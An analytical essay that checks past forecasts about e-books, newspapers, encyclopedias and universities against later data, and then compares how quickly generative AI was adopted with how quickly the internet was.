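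Some of print's recovery was luck. In 2015, adult colouring books brought in £20.3 million in Britain, as much as the whole growth in print sales that year. In the United States, children's and young-adult e-book sales fell 45.5% the same year, when publishers had nothing to match *Frozen* or the *Divergent* series.

Even a forecaster who saw that e-book growth had stalled could have gone wrong by assuming the stall was temporary. In *Print books are far from dead. But they're definitely on the decline*, Nusca (2015) argued that the dip was temporary and that the ceiling for e-books would probably rise as technology improved. He reported that digital books had about 20% of the market, roughly the same as a few years earlier. Ten years later, digital formats had 21.5% of trade revenue, but more than half of that came from audiobooks.

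### The sales that publishers' figures miss

Many self-published e-books have no ISBN, the number the trade uses to track sales, and their authors don't report to the publishers' association. The research site Author Earnings estimated that self-published authors, independent authors and Amazon's own imprints sold more than 260 million e-books in the United States in 2016, for over $850 million. Amazon's total e-book sales rose 4% between early 2015 and early 2016, while the association recorded a fall.

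Including these sales makes PwC's forecast look better, but still not good. Adding $850 million to both the e-book revenue and the total revenue of the reporting publishers in 2017 raises the e-book share from 14% to about 23% and lowers the log error from +1.26 to +0.79. This adjustment is rough because it combines figures from two years and probably mixes what readers paid with what publishers received.

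The gap matters more for a forecast about reading than for one about money, because the uncounted e-books sold for a little over $3 each and so make up a much larger share of books read than of revenue. Library loans and subscription reading widen this difference. Readers borrowed 379 million e-books in 2025 through OverDrive, a company that supplies digital lending to libraries, according to The New Publishing Standard. E-books have therefore replaced more print reading than revenue figures suggest, although nobody knows how many of those readers would otherwise have bought a printed copy.

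The prediction that e-books would overtake print in revenue was wrong even if some e-book sales went uncounted. Print trade books earned about $16.6 billion in 2025, while the association's e-book total was $2.2 billion, so uncounted e-book sales would have to exceed $14 billion for e-books to overtake print. The association's annual estimate also draws on research into self-publishing, so it may already include some of those sales.

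### Newspapers outlived their deadlines but lost the advertising

In June 2008, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, told the Washington Post that within ten years there would be "no newspapers, no magazines that are delivered in paper form" (Whoriskey, 2008, *Microsoft’s Steve Ballmer unplugged*). When the interviewer questioned the ten-year timeline, Ballmer replied that it didn't matter to his fundamental point whether it took eight years or fourteen. He made a similar prediction a year later at an advertising festival in Cannes (Sellers, 2009, *Power Point*).

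Ballmer's answer is unusually easy to score because he gave a margin of error. The table shows the American newspaper business in the year he spoke, ten years later and fourteen years later. The circulation and revenue figures come from Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023). The jobs figures, also from Pew, appear in Farish's *Among the Latest Cost-Cutting Moves*.

| | 2008 | 2018 | 2022 |
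|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circulation, print and digital | 48.6 million | 28.6 million | 20.9 million |
| Advertising revenue | $37.8bn | $14.3bn | $9.8bn |
| Revenue from readers | $10.1bn | $11.0bn | $11.6bn |
| Newsroom jobs | about 71,000 | | about 31,000 (in 2020) |

Publishers were still printing newspapers in 2022, so the forecast Ballmer made in his interview was wrong even with four extra years. But newspaper advertising revenue had fallen 62% by 2018 and 74% by 2022. He also said in that interview that media and advertising would be "turned upside down", which was true of newspapers.

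In October 2010, the Australian futurist Ross Dawson published *Newspaper Extinction Timeline*, in which he predicted when newspapers "in their current form" would become insignificant in more than 50 countries and cities. He gave 2017 for the United States, 2019 for Britain and Iceland, 2039 for Argentina, and 2040 onward for the rest of the world. In the timeline's notes, he distinguished insignificance from the death of news on paper, but he didn't give a threshold for insignificance.

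Seven years later, Dawson (2017), in *Review of the Newspaper Extinction Timeline*, defined the threshold for extinction as less than 2.5% of total advertising revenue and conceded that he had been "definitely wrong" about the United States. American newspapers earned $16.5 billion from advertising in 2017, of which about 69%, or roughly $11.4 billion, came from print. Advertisers in the country spent about $200 billion in total that year, so print newspapers received between 5% and 6%.

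By 2022, however, print newspaper advertising had fallen to about $5 billion, while total advertising had grown to well over $250 billion. Print newspapers probably crossed Dawson's threshold around 2020 or 2021, three or four years later than he forecast. He predicted the money fairly well, though critics mostly remember him for being wrong about paper. This estimate is rough because it applies the digital share at a few large companies to the whole industry.

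Dawson came to think that his earliest dates were too aggressive, but he also expected newspapers in countries such as China, Russia and India to decline sooner than he had forecast. He had meant to provoke executives into acting, and he heard of many boards that had used the timeline to create urgency. He also heard that a South African media company had used the distant date for its country, 2037, as a reason not to hurry.

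### The line that ended in the 2040s

In *The Vanishing Newspaper*, Philip Meyer, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, drew a straight line through the falling share of Americans who read a paper every day and extended it to zero. He is well known for the resulting date, but he did not really mean it as a forecast. Newswatch's *A Bright Future for Newspapers* (2005) gives the date as October 2044 and quotes Meyer calling it an "attention-getting device". In *The Elite Newspaper of the Future*, Meyer (2008) gives April 2043 and complains that readers took the wrong message from the book. He expected the line to bend, and he pointed out that the industry would collapse long before readership reached zero because no publisher would keep printing until one reader was left.

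The forecast date of 2044 hasn't arrived, but the decline so far can be checked. A straight line from weekday circulation of 54.6 million in 2004 to zero in 2044 passes through 30 million in 2022. Actual circulation that year was 20.9 million, so the line was too high, with a log error of +0.36. Meyer used survey answers about daily reading, so this tests the method rather than his own numbers. People ridiculed the extrapolation as too gloomy, but circulation fell further than the straight line implied, at least over those 18 years.

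That conclusion depends on what counts as a newspaper reader. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal have sold millions of digital subscriptions that don't fully appear in the standard circulation figures. Adding them raises the 2022 total to 43.0 million and turns an 8% fall from the previous year into a 12% rise. Most local papers have no comparable digital sales. Two national titles can therefore make a forecast for the whole industry look too gloomy, even though some towns have been left without a local paper.

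The Newswatch article was itself an optimistic forecast. Its writer argued that no part of the news business was as secure as the average daily. He wrote that new media rarely eliminate old ones, and that newspapers had local monopolies, the largest reporting staffs in town and profits of about 23 cents on every dollar of revenue. He was right that newspapers would adapt rather than vanish. But newspaper advertising revenue peaked at $49.4 billion in the year he wrote and had fallen 44% by 2009. High profits were a poor sign of safety because they came from the monopoly that the internet was about to end.

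The recession explains part of that fall but not the declines that followed. Newspaper advertising dropped by about 27% in 2009, and then by 6 to 8% each year from 2010 to 2015, while the economy was growing again, according to Tow Center's *By the Numbers Essential Data on the Newspaper Industry, 2007-2016*. Revenue from readers held up, partly because publishers charged the remaining readers more. In 2020 it exceeded advertising revenue for the first time in Pew's series, which goes back to 1956.

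These figures also allow a rough check of Forrester's 1999 forecast that newspapers would lose 18% of expected revenue. Newspaper advertising came to $48.2 billion in 2004, 4% more than in 1999. If publishers had expected 25% growth over those five years, they ended up 17% short, very close to Forrester's figure, but if they had expected no growth, they lost nothing. Advertising peaked a year later, so a publisher who checked the forecast in 2004 would have missed the decline that followed.

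The decline has continued. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, found that the number of newspapers had fallen from 7,325 in 2005 to 4,490, and the number of people working at them from 365,460 to 91,550 (Fortune, 2025). Fewer than 1,000 dailies remain, and more than 80% of those print on fewer than seven days a week, according to Poynter. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reported that nearly three papers closed every week in the year to October 2026, and that 238 counties had no local source of news. Newspapers' websites were also losing readers before AI answers began to reduce search traffic. Average monthly visitors to the sites of the 50 largest papers fell from 13.9 million in late 2020 to 8.8 million in late 2022.

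### Encyclopedias were almost completely replaced

Printed encyclopedias come closest to the complete replacement that the Fisher–Pry model predicts. Encyclopaedia Britannica sold about 120,000 printed sets in the United States in 1990, its best year. In March 2012 the company announced that it would stop printing. It had sold only about 8,000 sets of the final edition, 93% fewer than in 1990. World Book, which sells largely to schools and libraries, went on printing a set, so even here the digital share did not quite reach 100%.

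Britannica's sales had more than halved by the mid-1990s, before most American homes had an internet connection, so the internet did not start the collapse. In 1993 Microsoft released Encarta, an encyclopedia on CD-ROM, and many families got a copy with a new computer. Britannica was far more detailed but cost well over $1,000. Parents who would once have bought a set to help their children at school could now buy a computer instead.

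Encarta then lost to Wikipedia, which was free and covered far more subjects. Microsoft closed Encarta in 2009, three years before Britannica ended its print edition. Like the fuels that Marchetti and colleagues studied, Encarta faced a newer competitor before it could win the market. A forecaster in 1995 could have correctly predicted that digital encyclopedias would replace printed ones and still been badly wrong in expecting Microsoft to own the market. Wikipedia may in turn lose readers to AI assistants.

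Britannica survived the decline of its printed encyclopedia. By 2012, printed sets brought in less than 1% of its revenue, and most of the rest came from teaching materials for schools. A company can lose nearly all sales of its original product to a substitute and still earn money from other products.

### The parts of the bundle that could leave

A newspaper was a bundle of mostly unrelated things. Meyer remembered a fellow Navy trainee who bought a paper every day in 1953, during the Korean War, did the crossword and threw the rest away. His purchase helped pay for the war reporting he didn't read. Advertisers paid most of the cost because the bundle reached nearly everyone in town.

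Meyer explains that the internet broke this arrangement because sending information to one more reader costs almost nothing online, while a newspaper pays for paper, ink and delivery with every copy. Starting a website is also cheap, so someone could offer a single item from the bundle on its own, without employing any reporters.

Classified advertising was the easiest part of the newspaper for websites to take over. Someone looking for a flat wants to search by price and neighbourhood, which is easier on a website than in a printed column, and the listings are just as useful without news beside them. Newspapers could not compete with Craigslist on price because it offered most listings free. Meyer called its founder, Craig Newmark, a "bad competitor", meaning one who seemed more interested in serving the public than in making money.

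The loss was large because newspapers had come to depend on these ads. Classifieds rose from 18% of newspaper advertising revenue in 1950 to 40% in 2000, when they were worth about $19 billion. But annual advertising revenue fell by about $39 billion between 2000 and 2022. Even if every classified ad had gone, about $20 billion of that loss would have come from other advertisers, who followed readers to websites that could show each person different ads.

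Losing one part of the bundle may also have weakened the others. Newsroom employment grew from 43,000 in 1978 to a peak of 56,900 in 1990, and the decline in readership paused in the 1980s. Meyer concluded that more journalists had kept more people reading. If he is right, a paper that loses its classifieds and cuts its newsroom will then lose readers and, with them, its remaining advertisers. But he relied on one episode, and prosperous papers with stable readerships might have hired more journalists anyway.

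Reporting was harder to replace than listings because somebody still has to pay for it. The internet supplied listings, the profitable part of the newspaper, but left reporting without a source of money. Medill's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) finds that digital-only local news sites, almost all of them in cities, don't come close to making up for the newspapers and jobs lost.

Most people opened an encyclopedia to look something up, which takes a minute and is faster on a computer, so printed encyclopedias had almost no other source of demand. Novels are different because people read them at length and gain little from being able to search them. Readers also choose and buy each novel separately, so it earns its own income. Newspaper reporting lost the income that supported it when job ads moved online, but children's picture books did not lose theirs when romance readers moved to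 e-books.

This explanation is easier to give now than it was at the time. Meyer, who had studied newspapers for three decades, wrote that he was "ashamed to admit" that his book didn't mention Newmark. But some people saw the risk to classified advertising well before the collapse. Jupiter Communications estimated it in 1999, six years before newspaper advertising peaked, by asking what would happen to one kind of advertisement rather than when newspapers would die.

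## Forecasts about universities, libraries and other organisations

Internet experts expected universities to change almost as much as newspapers. In September 2004 the Pew Internet Project e-mailed technology specialists to ask how much the internet would change eleven kinds of institution or activity over the next ten years, from 1 (no change) to 10 (radical change). *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports the answers of 1,286 people. News and publishing had the highest average, 8.46, followed by education at 7.98, workplaces at 7.84 and health care at 7.63. Families scored 6.24, and religion came last at 4.69.

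Pew encouraged the people it invited to forward the survey to colleagues and friends, and about half of those who replied were online before 1993. The averages therefore describe the views of interested specialists who chose to answer, not of a random sample.

Pew's respondents were right to rank news first among the institutions they expected to change in the next decade, given what happened to newspaper advertising. Their view of education is odder. Asked what had disappointed them about the previous decade, they said they were startled that educational institutions had changed so little, when many people had expected schools to change fast. They still ranked education second for the next decade.

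One of the survey's statements about education was specific enough to check. It predicted that within ten years most students would spend at least part of their school days in virtual classes, and 57% of the experts agreed while 18% disagreed. *Distance Learners in Higher Education* (Postsecondary National Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 28.3% of American college students took at least one online course in 2014. If "most" means at least half, the log error is at least +0.57. The share was above half by the autumn of 2022, after the pandemic forced colleges to teach online, and was 54.7% in 2024. The experts were right about the direction but up to eight years early, at least for colleges. The statement also covered schools and had a second half about grouping students by interest. Elon University, Pew's partner, explains that the organisers deliberately built the 2004 questions in layers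 to spur discussion, which makes them awkward to score.

### What the experts expected of 2020

Elon and Pew ran more of these canvassings, four of which asked about life in 2020. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight of the predictions in *Predicting the Internet*.

In the most relevant forecast, from the 2009–10 round, 72% of the experts agreed that online cooperation would make governments, businesses, non-profits and other mainstream institutions significantly more efficient and responsive by 2020. Another 26% chose the alternative, that these institutions would mostly keep their twentieth-century ways of dealing with the public. Vogels and her co-authors found that government responsiveness had risen in most countries by 2019, but that most Americans doubted their elected officials were responsive. The statement named no measure of efficiency or responsiveness, so a grader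 could defend either answer.

The forecast about mobile access is easier to judge. In 2005–06, 56% of the experts surveyed expected mobile communications to be available to anyone, anywhere, at extremely low cost. By 2020 about 93% of the world's population had 3G coverage or better, so they were nearly right about availability, but they were wrong about price. A gigabyte of data cost 88 cents on average in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $75.20 in Zimbabwe, less than 600 miles away. Use also lagged far behind coverage. Only 53.6% of the world's population was online in 2019.

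The largest majority, 81%, agreed in 2009–10 that the internet would enhance human intelligence by 2020. The statement was a reply to the writer Nicholas Carr, who had asked in 2008 whether Google was making people stupid. Researchers have since found signs that internet use harms attention, but also support for the idea that it lets people go beyond what they have learned. The forecast can't be scored because there is no agreed definition of intelligence. Jamais Cascio, who had argued against Carr, said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion.

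Each of these percentages is the share of respondents who picked one scenario out of two. A respondent who thought that scenario barely more likely than the other counts the same as one who was certain, so the percentages are not probabilities and cannot be used to calculate a Brier score.

Stephen Downes, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, had predicted much greater change than the 72%. He wrote in 2009–10 that by 2020 the replacement of industrial-age institutions would be well under way, and that people would clearly be governing and educating themselves. Ten years later he told the Elon researchers, "I was surprised how slowly it has all happened." He now thought the process would take 20 or 30 years and expected the change to be plain only after another ten. He blamed inertia more than resistance, saying people will not change how they do things until they see a compelling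 reason and the change is easy.

### Campuses, closures and online courses

Downes had also helped launch one of the first massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join. The boldest predictions about universities concern this kind of distance teaching.

The management writer Peter Drucker predicted in a 1997 interview with Forbes, "Thirty years from now the big university campuses will be relics. Universities won't survive." According to a mailing-list post from that February, *Drucker Says "Universities Won't Survive"*, he thought costs were out of control, with no visible improvement in the education, while colleges were starting to deliver classes by satellite and two-way video at a fraction of the price. James Duderstadt, a former president of the University of Michigan, recalled in *Transforming the University to Serve the Digital Age* that he was amused by the flurry of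 e-mail that followed there.

Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford professor, opened his artificial intelligence class to everyone online in 2011 and then founded Udacity, a company offering free courses. According to Wired's profile of him, quoted in Allen (2012), he imagined that in ten years job applicants would tout Udacity degrees, and that in fifty years only ten institutions would deliver higher education. Past Speaks' *Fifty years from now, there will be only ten institutions* (2012) guessed that Thrun expected nobody to pay for a local university of uncertain quality if the best ones gave their material away.

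Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor known for his theory of disruptive innovation, made at least three predictions about how many universities would fail. In February 2013 he said that perhaps half of universities, including state schools, would be in bankruptcy in 15 years. Later that year he and Michael Horn made a milder prediction in the New York Times, that the bottom quarter of every tier would disappear or merge within 10 to 15 years. In 2017 he shortened the 15 years in his first prediction to "probably nine years", according to ListEdTech, a firm that tracks education technology.

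| Forecast | Made | Due | Record so far (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drucker: big campuses will be relics | 1997 | 2027 | About 14.1 million students took classes in person in 2023 |
| Thrun: ten institutions left in the world | 2012 | 2062 | About 3,800 degree-granting institutions in 2024–25 |
| Christensen: half of universities bankrupt | 2013 | 2028 | About 15% had closed by 2022–23 |
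| Christensen: the same, sooner | 2017 | 2026 | 20% fewer institutions in 2024–25 than in 2012–13 |
| Christensen and Horn: bottom quarter of every tier gone or merged | 2013 | 2023–2028 | For-profits down by about a third by 2020–21, the rest by about 4% |

Drucker's deadline is a few months away. American colleges enrolled 14.5 million students in 1997 and 19.0 million in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). But Drucker was talking about campuses, and 26.1% of students in 2023 took all their courses online. That leaves about 14.1 million who attended at least one class in person, only 3% below the 1997 total, so online students account for roughly the whole increase. At public four-year universities, which include most of the big campuses he had in mind, NCES found that only 19.4% of students studied entirely online.

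He was more accurate about how universities would teach. The number of students taking no online courses fell 40%, from about 14.5 million in 2014 to 8.7 million in 2023. Most of the drop came from students who stayed enrolled at universities but took some of their courses online.

The accuracy of Christensen's forecast depends on which count of closures is used. NCES lists 726 closures between 2013–14 and 2022–23, or 15% of the 4,726 degree-granting institutions in its *Number of educational institutions, by level and control of institution* for 2012–13. If closures continue at the recent rate of about 33 a year, the figure will reach 19% by 2028, for a log error of +0.97. ListEdTech's much broader count has 26% of institutions closing in the ten years after the prediction. ListEdTech suggested that Christensen could still be right on his original timetable, but at the same average pace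 its count would reach only about 40% by 2028.

The 2017 version of the forecast has now reached its deadline, and it has failed by any of these counts. The number of degree-granting institutions had fallen to about 3,800 by 2024–25, according to Education Research Report (2025). This 20% drop is a net figure, so new colleges offset some of the losses, but it includes colleges lost to mergers.

Horn (2018) later explained, in *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade*, that he and Christensen were predicting a failure rate that includes mergers, acquisitions and bankruptcies from which a college might recover. On that definition, their milder forecast of a quarter by 2028 looks reasonable, since the 20% fall by 2024–25 is close to it. But the forecast covered every tier, and of the 726 closures, 581 were for-profit colleges, 141 were private nonprofits and four were public.

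The same article contains a forecast that did well. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, found that an average of five public and nonprofit four-year colleges closed each year between 2004 and 2014, and predicted in 2015 that the rate would triple by 2017. NCES lists 12 closures in that group for 2016–17, 12 for 2017–18 and 15 for 2018–19. Moody's looked two years ahead at one kind of college, using a rate it could already observe.

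Thrun's prediction for 2022 is too vague to score because it doesn't say how many applicants would have Udacity degrees. The record of similar courses is discouraging. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examines the courses that Harvard and MIT offered on edX, the platform they founded. The study covered 261 courses, many of them run several times, between October 2012 and May 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Online university courses for the masses fail to materialise*. Most learners never came back after their first year, and participation grew almost entirely in the world's richest countries. The low completion rate did not improve over the six years, and EdSurge's *Article in Journal Science Argues MOOC Participation Is Declining as Providers Pivot* (2019) reports that it fell.

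Completion is a harsh test for a free online course, since some people sign up just to watch a lecture or two. Headline figures of 100,000 students per class still included those people. Completion is the right test for Thrun's purposes, though, because nobody can claim a degree without finishing it.

His other deadline, 2062, is 36 years away. If the number of American institutions keeps falling at its average rate since 2012–13, about 1,900 will be left by then.

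### Libraries

Libraries are a poorer test of forecasts than universities. Fox and her colleagues left them off their list of eleven institutions, and the obvious measures of decline, such as visits, loans and budgets, can move in opposite directions. Visitor counts miss e-book loans through OverDrive, so a town whose residents switched from paper to e-books could appear to be abandoning its library. Anyone forecasting that AI assistants will make libraries decline needs to specify which measure they mean.

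College libraries are part of larger organisations. *Postsecondary Enrollment, Finance, Employees in Postsecondary Education and Academic Libraries* (Education Research Report, 2026) describes how NCES surveys college libraries along with enrolment, finance and staff. Students who stop using the library still pay the tuition that supports it, so its prospects depend more on the university than on how people look things up.

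### What protects a university

Drucker and Thrun both treated universities mainly as suppliers of lectures. If lectures were all they supplied, free lectures should have done them great damage, but several other things keep universities open.

The most obvious thing missing from free online courses was the credential. Students can learn from a lecture, but employers recognise the degree, which Harvard and MIT did not give away with their free courses. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's paper is subtitled *From Teaching the World to Online Professional Degrees*, which describes what the course providers did next. They had started with lectures, which were easy to copy, and ended up selling degrees, which universities already charged for. With newspapers, by contrast, online competitors started with the classified ads, which the papers already charged for.

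State funding also protects public colleges, and newspapers have no equivalent. Kelchen's *An Updated Look at the Financial Health of American Higher Education* examined 2,779 public and nonprofit colleges and found that state funding for the median public college rose 45% between 2015 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Fourteen of the colleges lost at least $100 million over the decade, most of them public institutions in California and New York. Of the 726 institutions that closed over ten years, only four were public colleges, which suggests that this protection is strong, although public colleges also tend to be larger.

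The law reinforces both. Students get federal aid through government-approved institutions. The Education Department's definition of distance education also requires "regular and substantive interaction" between students and an instructor. A recorded lecture doesn't meet that definition by itself, and a course taught only by an AI assistant would probably have trouble meeting it. Horn thinks federal aid did further harm by "gumming up" the disruption. In his account, easy revenue encouraged some of the for-profit universities that pioneered online teaching to enrol students indiscriminately, and discouraged them from cutting costs.

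It is less clear that the campus itself protects universities. Four in five students at public four-year universities still take some classes in person, and many presumably want the company as well as the teaching. But universities have to maintain their buildings and repay the debt on them, and tenured staff are hard to let go. Horn points out that these fixed costs endanger a small college as soon as its enrolment drops.

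Habit seems to influence college enrolment more than opinion does. In an August 2026 Gallup poll, only 31% of Americans called a college education "very important", down from 70% in 2013. Yet the share of students going to college straight after high school fell only from 68% in 2014 to 63% in 2024 (Barshay, 2026, *Americans may have soured on college*). Horn attributes this habit partly to loyal alumni, cautious employers, and parents who help to pay.

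The for-profit colleges give a rough idea of which protections matter. They could award degrees and take students with federal aid, and they were early to online teaching, with 65% of their students fully online by 2023, yet they accounted for four-fifths of the closures. They had no state appropriations and probably had weaker reputations. They also differed from other colleges in other ways, so this is weak evidence that a credential protects a university only as long as people respect it.

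### Does protection only delay the end?

Horn replied to critics who mocked the 50% prediction that many disruptive innovations take a generation to have their full effect, and that higher education would be especially slow for the reasons above. He wrote that the predictions might be off but were "directionally correct". Downes argued in much the same way when he gave organisations another ten years.

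Nobody can prove a forecast wrong if it has no date. PwC's predicted crossover from print to e-books was also always a few years off. Still, some consequences of the argument can be checked earlier. If protection were only holding back a replacement, closures should be speeding up, and students should be leaving for something other than a university.

In 2018 Horn said that closures were accelerating in every segment. They reached 236 in 2018–19, then fell to 53 the following year and to between 32 and 34 in each of the next three years. Kelchen counts a record 17 closure announcements in 2024, seven in 2025 and eight by the summer of 2026. He expects a small increase but not a wave of closures, mainly because college leaders now cut costs sooner.

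Students who leave one college mostly seem to move to another. In the decade to 2024, more than 300 of the colleges in Kelchen's data grew by over a third, more than 250 shrank by over a third, and the median college lost 4.5% of its students. Two of Horn's favourite disruptors, Western Governors University and Southern New Hampshire University, are nonprofit universities. Total enrolment did fall by 2.4 million between 2010 and 2022, but it has risen since. Barshay attributes the fall to the job market, since people go to college when jobs are scarce and leave when jobs are plentiful. The share of students who study fully online has stayed at about 26% since 2022.

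Horn's view has some support. A calm decade doesn't show that an industry is safe, as newspapers found. The collapse in Americans' stated opinion of college could be an early sign of trouble. Horn expected the number of 18-year-olds to start falling steeply in some regions from 2026, and that decline will also test weaker colleges harder than anything in the past ten years has.

Picciano quotes another conclusion from Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's paper, that new education technologies are rarely disruptive and instead become "domesticated by existing cultures and systems". This fits the enrolment figures better than the delay argument does, because online teaching replaced a great many classroom hours but universities provided most of it. But "delay" is probably the right word for a small college with few applicants and heavy debts, and it may be little comfort to its staff that another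 university gets the students.

### AI-era forecasts and the 2026 figures

Horn made a new forecast in *Will 40% of U.S. colleges close*, a December 2025 interview. He said that 15% of American colleges had already closed or merged and that up to 40% could close in the next five or six years, which he attributed to demographics and changing demand. He expects AI to increase the need for continuous learning and elite universities to remain stable.

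Horn's forecast is due in 2030 or 2031. If 40% means two-fifths of the 3,800 institutions that remain, between 250 and 300 would have to disappear each year. If it includes the 15% already gone, the figure is still about 200 to 240. NCES counted 33 closures in 2022–23, and the most in any year since its records began in 1969 was 236. Because Horn said "up to" 40%, a much smaller number would not contradict his forecast.

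So far AI has not visibly reduced the number of people going to college. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) puts total enrolment this autumn 0.2% above last year's. Undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%, with community colleges up 1.2%, while master's enrolment fell 3.7%. The estimates cover only institutions that reported in every year compared, so they leave out colleges that closed. Final figures are due in January.

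Students' choice of subjects has changed much more. Enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, while enrolment in health subjects grew 6.2% at four-year colleges. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links this year's shifts to affordability, new limits on federal graduate loans and AI-driven uncertainty in technology fields. The loan limits may explain the fall in master's students, but they can't explain why undergraduates are avoiding computing. If students were dropping out to learn from an AI assistant instead, health courses should be losing them too. More likely, young people worry about what AI will do to programming jobs and are enrolling in other subjects.

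## How fast AI assistants have spread

The students who are avoiding computing degrees are also among the keenest users of AI assistants. According to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, more than 75% of students aged 16 and over in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14% of people aged 55 to 75. Claims that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology usually concern whole populations, though, and many rely on one American survey. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, relies on it for the claim that the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two.

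### The survey behind the comparison

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions about AI to an online survey they had run since 2020. The survey company Qualtrics recruits the respondents from a panel of about 15 million people. The panel is not a random sample of Americans, so the economists set targets for respondents' age, education, income and other characteristics, then weighted the answers to match the government's Current Population Survey. The August and November 2024 rounds had more than 10,000 responses from adults aged 18 to 64.

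Bick and his co-authors copied the wording of the government's questions about earlier technologies as closely as they could. In 1984 government interviewers asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job, and in 2001 they began asking whether people used the internet at any location. Bick and his co-authors first defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked whether respondents had heard of it. The 25.5% who had not heard of it skipped the remaining questions. They asked everyone else, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then asked about use outside work.

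None of these questions specifies a time period, so someone who opens ChatGPT twice a year can truthfully answer yes. The comparison with home computers is also inexact. In 1984 the interviewers asked about computers "at home", while Bick and colleagues asked about AI anywhere outside work, because people use it on their phones. This difference probably explains a little of the gap between the 34% who used AI outside work in 2024 and the 5% who used a computer at home in 1984, but most of the gap must be real.

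People who answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology. To check, the economists asked the same questions in another company's online survey in December 2024 and found that 40.7% of respondents used AI, against 39.6% in their own. Pew, which samples postal addresses and includes people without internet access, found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. The economists found 29% later that year.

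Bick, Blandin and Deming have since raised their estimate of generative AI adoption in late 2024. Their working paper put it at nearly 40% of working-age adults, but the published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), puts it at 45%. The working paper also found that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, while the published version found that it had spread faster. Their quarterly series in the FRED database, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, now gives 44.6% for the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% for the second quarter of 2026. Comparing the working paper's figure with the latest one would therefore show growth of about 22 percentage points instead of 17.

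### Moving the internet's start date

Bick and colleagues measure AI adoption from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, PC adoption from the IBM PC's release in 1981, and internet adoption from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down its NSFNet network and let the internet carry commercial traffic. They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT, and they print its answers in an appendix. They acknowledge that three popular computers went on sale in 1977. In 1984, 25% of workers used a computer, which was three years after the 1981 start date but seven years after 1977.

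Counting from 1995, 20% of Americans used the internet in its second year and 60% in its seventh. Generative AI reached 45% in its second year and 62% after three and a half years. However, the internet figures for those early years cover people of all ages, while the AI figures exclude anyone over 64. Pew found that 52% of all adults were online in 2000, but only 14% of those over 64, who made up about a sixth of adults. That implies roughly 60% of adults under 65 were already online that year, the internet's fifth.

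The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 60% under different start dates. Where the internet has two figures, the lower one is based on the 2000 estimate for adults under 65 and the higher one on the 2002 figure for all ages.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Years to about 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 1983, the invention date used by Comin and Mestieri | 17 to 19 |
| Internet | 1989, when Tim Berners-Lee invented the web | 11 to 13 |
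| Internet | 1993, when the Mosaic browser made the web easy to use | 7 to 9 |
| Internet | 1995, when commercial traffic began | 5 to 7 |
| Generative AI | 2020, when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to developers | 6 |
| Generative AI | November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 3.5 |

AI's lead over the internet in adoption ranges from nothing to fifteen years, depending on the start date chosen for each. The extremes are hard to defend, because hardly anyone could have bought internet access in 1983 and few people outside software companies could use GPT-3 in 2020. Counting from when ordinary people could easily sign up for each gives AI a lead of one and a half to three and a half years. That slightly understates AI's lead, because 14% of American adults were already online in 1995, while ChatGPT started with no users.

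AI use has still grown faster than internet use did when measured by the time taken to rise from one level to another, rather than from a start date. AI use among working-age Americans rose from 51.9% to 61.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Pew found that internet use among all American adults took three years to rise from 52% to 61%. Pew's figures include people over 64, who were slow to go online, so the difference between comparable age groups is smaller. The share of homes with internet access rose by nearly nine percentage points in about a year after the Census Bureau's 2000 survey, almost as fast as the recent rise in AI use.

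Most of AI's lead over the internet therefore comes from its first 21 months, before the economists ran their first full survey. AI use rose from nothing to 45% by August 2024. It gained 17 points in the next 21 months, or about ten a year, while the internet gained about eight a year between 1997 and 2002. There is less evidence about AI's early months. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked students at Middlebury College in Vermont when they had started using AI for academic work. Under 10% had started before the spring of 2023, and 82.7% had by the autumn of 2024. Students at a selective college are not typical, and these had to remember dates up to two years back, but the increase is too large for poor memory to explain.

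### How much people use it

In December 2024, OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all, about four times as many as 21 months earlier. Someone who asks an assistant for one recipe a week counts the same in that total as a programmer who uses one all day.

According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90% of American users say they use generative AI weekly, but only a quarter, or about 15% of working-age adults, use it daily. In late 2024, according to the working paper, 23% of users had used it every day in the previous week. Adoption has since grown by more than a third, but the share of users who use it daily has hardly changed. Early users may well be using it more than they did, with lighter users who joined later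 pulling the average down.

Another poll suggests that people who use AI are using it more often. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked Americans how often they used AI for personal activities. Between April and November 2025, the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%, and the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Daily users rose from 29% to 34% of all users, but the November poll had only 1,090 respondents, so that five-point change could easily be noise. The question also covered any kind of AI.

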